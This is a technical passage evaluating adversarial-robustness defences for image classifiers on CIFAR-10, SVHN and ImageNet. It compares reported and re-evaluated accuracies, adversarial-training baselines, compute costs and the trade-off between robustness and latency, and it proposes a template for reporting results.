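The table shows accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255 except for closed-loop control, which Croce and colleagues tested at 2/255. The slowdown is relative to the same model without the defence.

| Defence | Slowdown | Reported | Re-evaluated | Without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| ATLD+ | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
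| Anti-adversary | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| AID-Purifier | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| HD | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Closed-loop control | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| ADP | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Natural supervision | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| SOAP | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

For closed-loop control, the 34.5% comes from Croce and colleagues' own repeat of the developers' test. The developers had reported 50%.

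Every reported figure was too high. One cause was that some developers attacked the undefended model and passed the results to the defended one, without realising that AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails. It fails often on a robust model, so most of the "attacked" images were unaltered. Croce and colleagues instead used the perturbations that raised the loss most, whether or not they had changed the label. In their tests, this lowered SODEF's accuracy from 60.9% to 52.2%.

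The last column matters more than the size of the correction. Of the five defences that started from an adversarially trained model, four made the model weaker and the anti-adversary defence made no difference. The drops of 1.7 points for SODEF and 1.0 for natural supervision could be due to chance. Croce and colleagues also ran natural supervision on batches of 50 images instead of 512, which may have weakened it. Even so, both defences added computation and neither showed any gain.

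The other four defences improved models that had little or no robustness. ADP gained the most, up to 33.7 points, but it took 176 times as long and was still less robust than any of the five adversarially trained models with no defence added.

### Two baselines for every defence

A defence therefore needs to be compared with both the same model without it and an adversarially trained model, which adds no time at inference. Either comparison alone can mislead. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, AID-Purifier raised accuracy under attack at a budget of 12/255 from 10.5% to 29.1%, or to 25.0% under a longer attack. But Croce and colleagues could get more than 40% from standard adversarial training without a cleaner.

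The opposite mistake is to put a cleaner in front of a strong classifier and compare the result only with weaker classifiers. The strong classifier may supply all of the robustness.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, is the best source for the second baseline. In spring 2026, its top CIFAR-10 model classified 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. The best standard WideResNet-70-16, the type of network that Kassis and colleagues used to classify DiffPure's cleaned images in several tests, scored 93.25% and 70.69%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the leading model scored 75.22% and 42.66%.

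DiffPure doesn't qualify for the leaderboard in *RobustBench*, where Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues accept only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation loop at inference. They argue that other defences often only make gradient attacks harder, though they make an exception for provable guarantees. These limits let them test every entry with AutoAttack, whereas adaptive attacks take a lot of time and, they write, "cannot be standardized by definition". A developer who wants to compare a cleaner with the leaderboard therefore has to supply the adaptive attack.

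The leaderboard lists outside results from stronger attacks, which show why the first baseline is useful. The next table covers SODEF and MeanSparse. MeanSparse is an add-on that simplifies a network's internal features after training. Each row compares a model with and without the add-on.

| Add-on and data | Model alone | With add-on, AutoAttack | With add-on, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (top model) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
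| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (second model) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| SODEF, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All four models do worse with the add-on than without it under the best known attack, although they seem to gain from it under AutoAttack.

### Counting training separately

Adversarial training can take a great deal of computation before deployment. *Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) notes that leading methods add between one million and 100 million synthetic images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The top model on RobustBench used 300 million. The 70.69% model used 50 million, and the title of its paper, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, suggests that a diffusion model generated them. A diffusion model can thus contribute to robustness during training instead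 of having to clean each incoming image.

Adding the computation for training to that for cleaning makes sense only for a known number of images. If adversarial training takes $C$ more GPU-seconds than ordinary training and a cleaner takes $c$ GPU-seconds per image, the cleaner uses less computation in total only up to

$$n^* = \frac{C}{c}$$

images. Suppose the extra training takes 5,000 GPU-hours (an invented figure). At 5.29 seconds per image, the time Kassis and colleagues measured for one cleaning, the cleaner has used more after about 3.4 million images. At 0.21 seconds, their time per copy in large batches, it takes about 86 million. A service that handles a million images a day would pass the first point in four days and the second in three months.

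Some methods add little to either total. Singh and colleagues adjust the weights of a trained network's last layer once, before deployment, so that the network relies on features that are harder to perturb. The network keeps its size and speed, and they report consistent gains in robustness. A method like this still needs to be compared with the first baseline, because the add-ons in the table above also seemed to help at first.

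### Accuracy and time for DiffPure

Kassis and colleagues published enough numbers to put DiffPure's accuracy and running time in one table. They classified several cleaned copies of each CIFAR-10 image with a WideResNet-70-16 and took a majority vote.

| Copies | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Cleaning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.06% | 35.16% | 5.29 s |
| 10 | 91.02% | 39.45% | 6.54 s |
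| 128 | 92.19% | 47.72% | 26.53 s |

Going from 1 copy to 10 adds about 4 points of accuracy under attack and takes 1.25 seconds longer, a gain of about 3.4 points per extra second. Going from 10 to 128 adds about 8 more points but takes another 20 seconds, or about 0.4 points per extra second. Clean accuracy rises by 3 points over the whole range. Kassis and colleagues recommend 10 copies when speed matters and 64 to 128 when security matters more, and they report that accuracy levels off at around 128.

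These gains are uncertain, for reasons given in the section on random defences. Each accuracy under attack has a margin of error of about 6 points. The third row comes from a stronger attack, so the second step may gain more than 8 points. The first row may come from a stricter test, in which case the first step may gain less than 4. The times may be for GDMP instead of DiffPure.

This uncertainty does not affect the comparison with adversarial training. The best adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 scores 70.69% under attack at the same budget, 23 percentage points more than DiffPure with 128 copies. Its clean accuracy is also slightly higher, and it adds no cleaning time.

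### Dominance and the trade-off curve

Let $a$ be a defence's accuracy under attack and $t$ the time it adds. Defence A dominates defence B if

$$a_A \ge a_B \quad\text{and}\quad t_A \le t_B,$$

and at least one of the two is strictly better. Nobody who cares only about accuracy and time has a reason to choose a dominated defence. The defences that remain form a trade-off curve, on which more robustness always takes more time. The choice between them depends on how long users can wait.

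DiffPure's three settings all lie on such a curve if each is compared only with DiffPure using other numbers of copies. GDMP with 128 copies scored 32.8%, less than DiffPure with one copy, so it is not on the curve unless the difference is due to chance. Once the adversarially trained network is included, it is the only point left on the curve.

That result holds only for per-pixel changes of up to 8/255, the kind of attack the network was trained against, so each threat model needs its own curve. An operator who can't retrain the classifier, perhaps because another company supplies it, should leave out adversarially trained networks and compare only the cleaners.

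High clean accuracy can make a defence worth considering despite its other weaknesses. On ImageNet at 4/255, Lin and colleagues list an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2020 with 64.0% clean accuracy and 37.9% accuracy under attack. Kassis and colleagues measured 77.0% clean accuracy and 29.7% under attack for DiffPure with a WideResNet-50-2 and a vote over eight copies, which took about 25 seconds to clean. DiffPure is slower and less robust, but its clean accuracy is 13 points higher. An operator who rarely faces attacks might prefer it, although newer and larger adversarially trained networks probably narrow the gap.

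Each extra measure, such as clean accuracy or memory, makes it harder for one defence to dominate another. A developer who adds enough measures can find one on which almost any defence wins. It is better to choose the measures before seeing the results, and to drop a defence only if it loses by more than the margin of error.

### What one inflated accuracy does to the curve

Lin and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 shows how one wrong accuracy figure can change the conclusion. They list DiffPure at its originally published 70.64%, next to an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 and the same network with their own cleaner in front of it. The table combines these accuracies with their cleaning times, and its last column replaces DiffPure's figure with the one Kassis and colleagues measured using corrected gradients.

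| Defence | Added time | Accuracy as listed | With DiffPure corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | none | 67.73% | 67.73% |
| DiffPure | 1.49 s | 70.64% | 48.05% |
| Lin and colleagues' cleaner with that network | 12.39 s | 72.85% | 72.85% |

The listed accuracies suggest a trade-off in which waiting 1.5 seconds gains 3 points and waiting another 11 seconds gains 2 more. After the correction, the adversarially trained network beats DiffPure by almost 20 points. The timings did not change, so checking them more carefully would not have revealed the error in the accuracies.

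The third row's accuracy may be inflated too. Lin and colleagues report that their cleaner adds 5.1 points to a network that is already robust. Croce and colleagues studied five comparable defences whose developers had reported gains of 2.7 to 12.6 points over the models alone, and none of those gains held up. If Lin and colleagues' gain doesn't hold up either, only the adversarially trained network remains on the curve.

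An inflated figure also hurts developers who test their own work properly. Suppose a new cleaner takes one second and keeps 60% of images correct under a strong adaptive attack. It looks like a poor choice beside DiffPure's published 70.64% for anyone who can wait another half a second, but it is both faster and 12 points more robust if DiffPure's figure is 48.05%. Developers who compare cleaners should therefore rerun the strongest available attack on the older ones, or at least use the lowest credible published accuracy for each.

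### Reporting the cost of the test

Accuracy under attack depends on how much computation the evaluator spent, so a paper should report that as well. For a diffusion cleaner, the total is roughly

$$\text{GPU time} = \text{images} \times \text{attack steps} \times \text{time per step},$$

where the time per step depends on how many cleanings the attacker averages over. Kassis and colleagues give these times for a 40 GB A100. The last column below is calculated for one run of 100 steps on 256 images. It is an upper limit, because their attacks stop as soon as they succeed.

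| Data | Cleanings per gradient | Time per step | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 17 s | 121 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 53 s | 377 |
| ImageNet | 16 | 150 s | 1,067 |

The ImageNet time covers two batches of eight, at 75 seconds each. Batching makes these tests feasible, because processing the 128 cleanings one at a time would take up to 15,500 GPU-hours instead of 377. Even with batching, attacking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 128 cleanings per gradient could take 14,700 GPU-hours.

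The number of cleanings per gradient affects how strong the attack is, but it is easy to leave out of a results table. Kassis and colleagues computed the gradient for one CIFAR-10 image 20 times at each of several numbers of cleanings and measured how much the results differed. The differences kept shrinking up to about 64 cleanings, whereas earlier attacks typically used 10 to 20.

Conferences have begun to ask for some of this information. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has authors fill in a checklist that is published with the paper. It covers the type of GPU, the compute used for each experiment and in total, and whether the project used more compute than the paper reports, for example on failed experiments. It also includes a question about error bars, to which Kassis and colleagues answered "No", saying that error bars would have taken too much computation. That is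 a fair reason not to repeat the attacks, but the margin of error from a sample of 256 images can be calculated from the accuracy and the sample size, without any GPU time.

CVPR, a major computer-vision conference, introduced a compulsory compute form in 2026 that covers GPU and CPU use, training time and efficiency. Authors may use the form to explain why they are withholding the data, and those who complete it can earn awards such as an "Efficient CVPR" badge. The form may show how much computation the field uses. It doesn't affect acceptance, and reviewers don't see it, so it won't help them judge whether an attack was strong enough.

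### Does an expensive attack count in the defence's favour?

A long attack time doesn't make a defence more robust, but it could still deter attackers. Croce and colleagues suggest that slowness might become an advantage if attacking a defence takes even more computation than running it.

DiffPure makes attacking a single image much slower than defending it. A vote over 10 copies takes the defender 6.54 seconds, while 100 attack steps at 17 seconds each take the attacker 28 minutes, or 260 times as long. But the defender has to clean every image, while the attacker needs GPU time only for the images they attack. At that rate, cleaning a million images a day would take the defender about 1,800 GPU-hours. Attackers would have to target about 3,800 of those images, or one in 260, before they used as much GPU time in total as the defender.

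Attackers don't have to use the most computationally demanding method, and they can prepare images in advance, when computing is cheap. Some slow defences can also be broken by fast attacks. Croce and colleagues beat SODEF with perturbations made entirely on the undefended model, and attacked HD through a version of it that ran 5 optimisation steps instead of 20.

Some defences take a lot of human effort to attack, rather than a lot of GPU time. *BaRT*, which combines 25 kinds of random image transformation, went unbroken for three years before researchers beat it with a complicated adaptive attack, according to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Preprocessing Defenses* (2022). This delay has some value to an operator, but only if no attacker finds the method sooner and keeps it secret. Once someone publishes the attack, others can reuse it with little effort.

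The time and GPU memory an attack needs are therefore worth reporting, but in a separate column. Like accuracy under attack, each figure is only an upper bound, because someone may find an attack that needs less. These figures matter most when each successful attack is worth little, as when one spam message gets through, and least when one success is enough, as when someone opens a locked door.

### A template for the results table

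The rows should include the undefended model, an adversarially trained model, and a simple filter that lowers clean accuracy by about as much as the cleaner does. Each row needs these columns:

| Column | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Model, defence and settings | Lets readers match each defence with the same model without it |
| Perturbation budget and attacker's knowledge | Accuracies under different assumptions aren't comparable |
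| Clean accuracy | Shows the harm to ordinary images |
| Accuracy under the strongest adaptive attack, with its margin of error | Gives the tightest known upper bound on robustness |
| Number of cleanings and scoring rule | A vote and a worst case can differ by 30 points |
| Added latency, with GPU and batch size | Shows how much longer each user waits |
| Images per second | Determines how many GPUs a service needs |
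| Added peak GPU memory | Shows whether the defence fits beside the model |
| Extra training, in GPU-hours and images | Keeps one-off work apart from work on every image |
| Attack steps, cleanings per gradient and GPU-hours | Shows how hard the evaluator tried |
| Number of test images | Lets readers check the margin of error and the arithmetic |

Readers can also use the last column to catch small mistakes. An accuracy measured on 256 images must be a whole number divided by 256, but DiffPure's 47.72% is not. The nearest possible value is 47.66%, or 122 images classified correctly.
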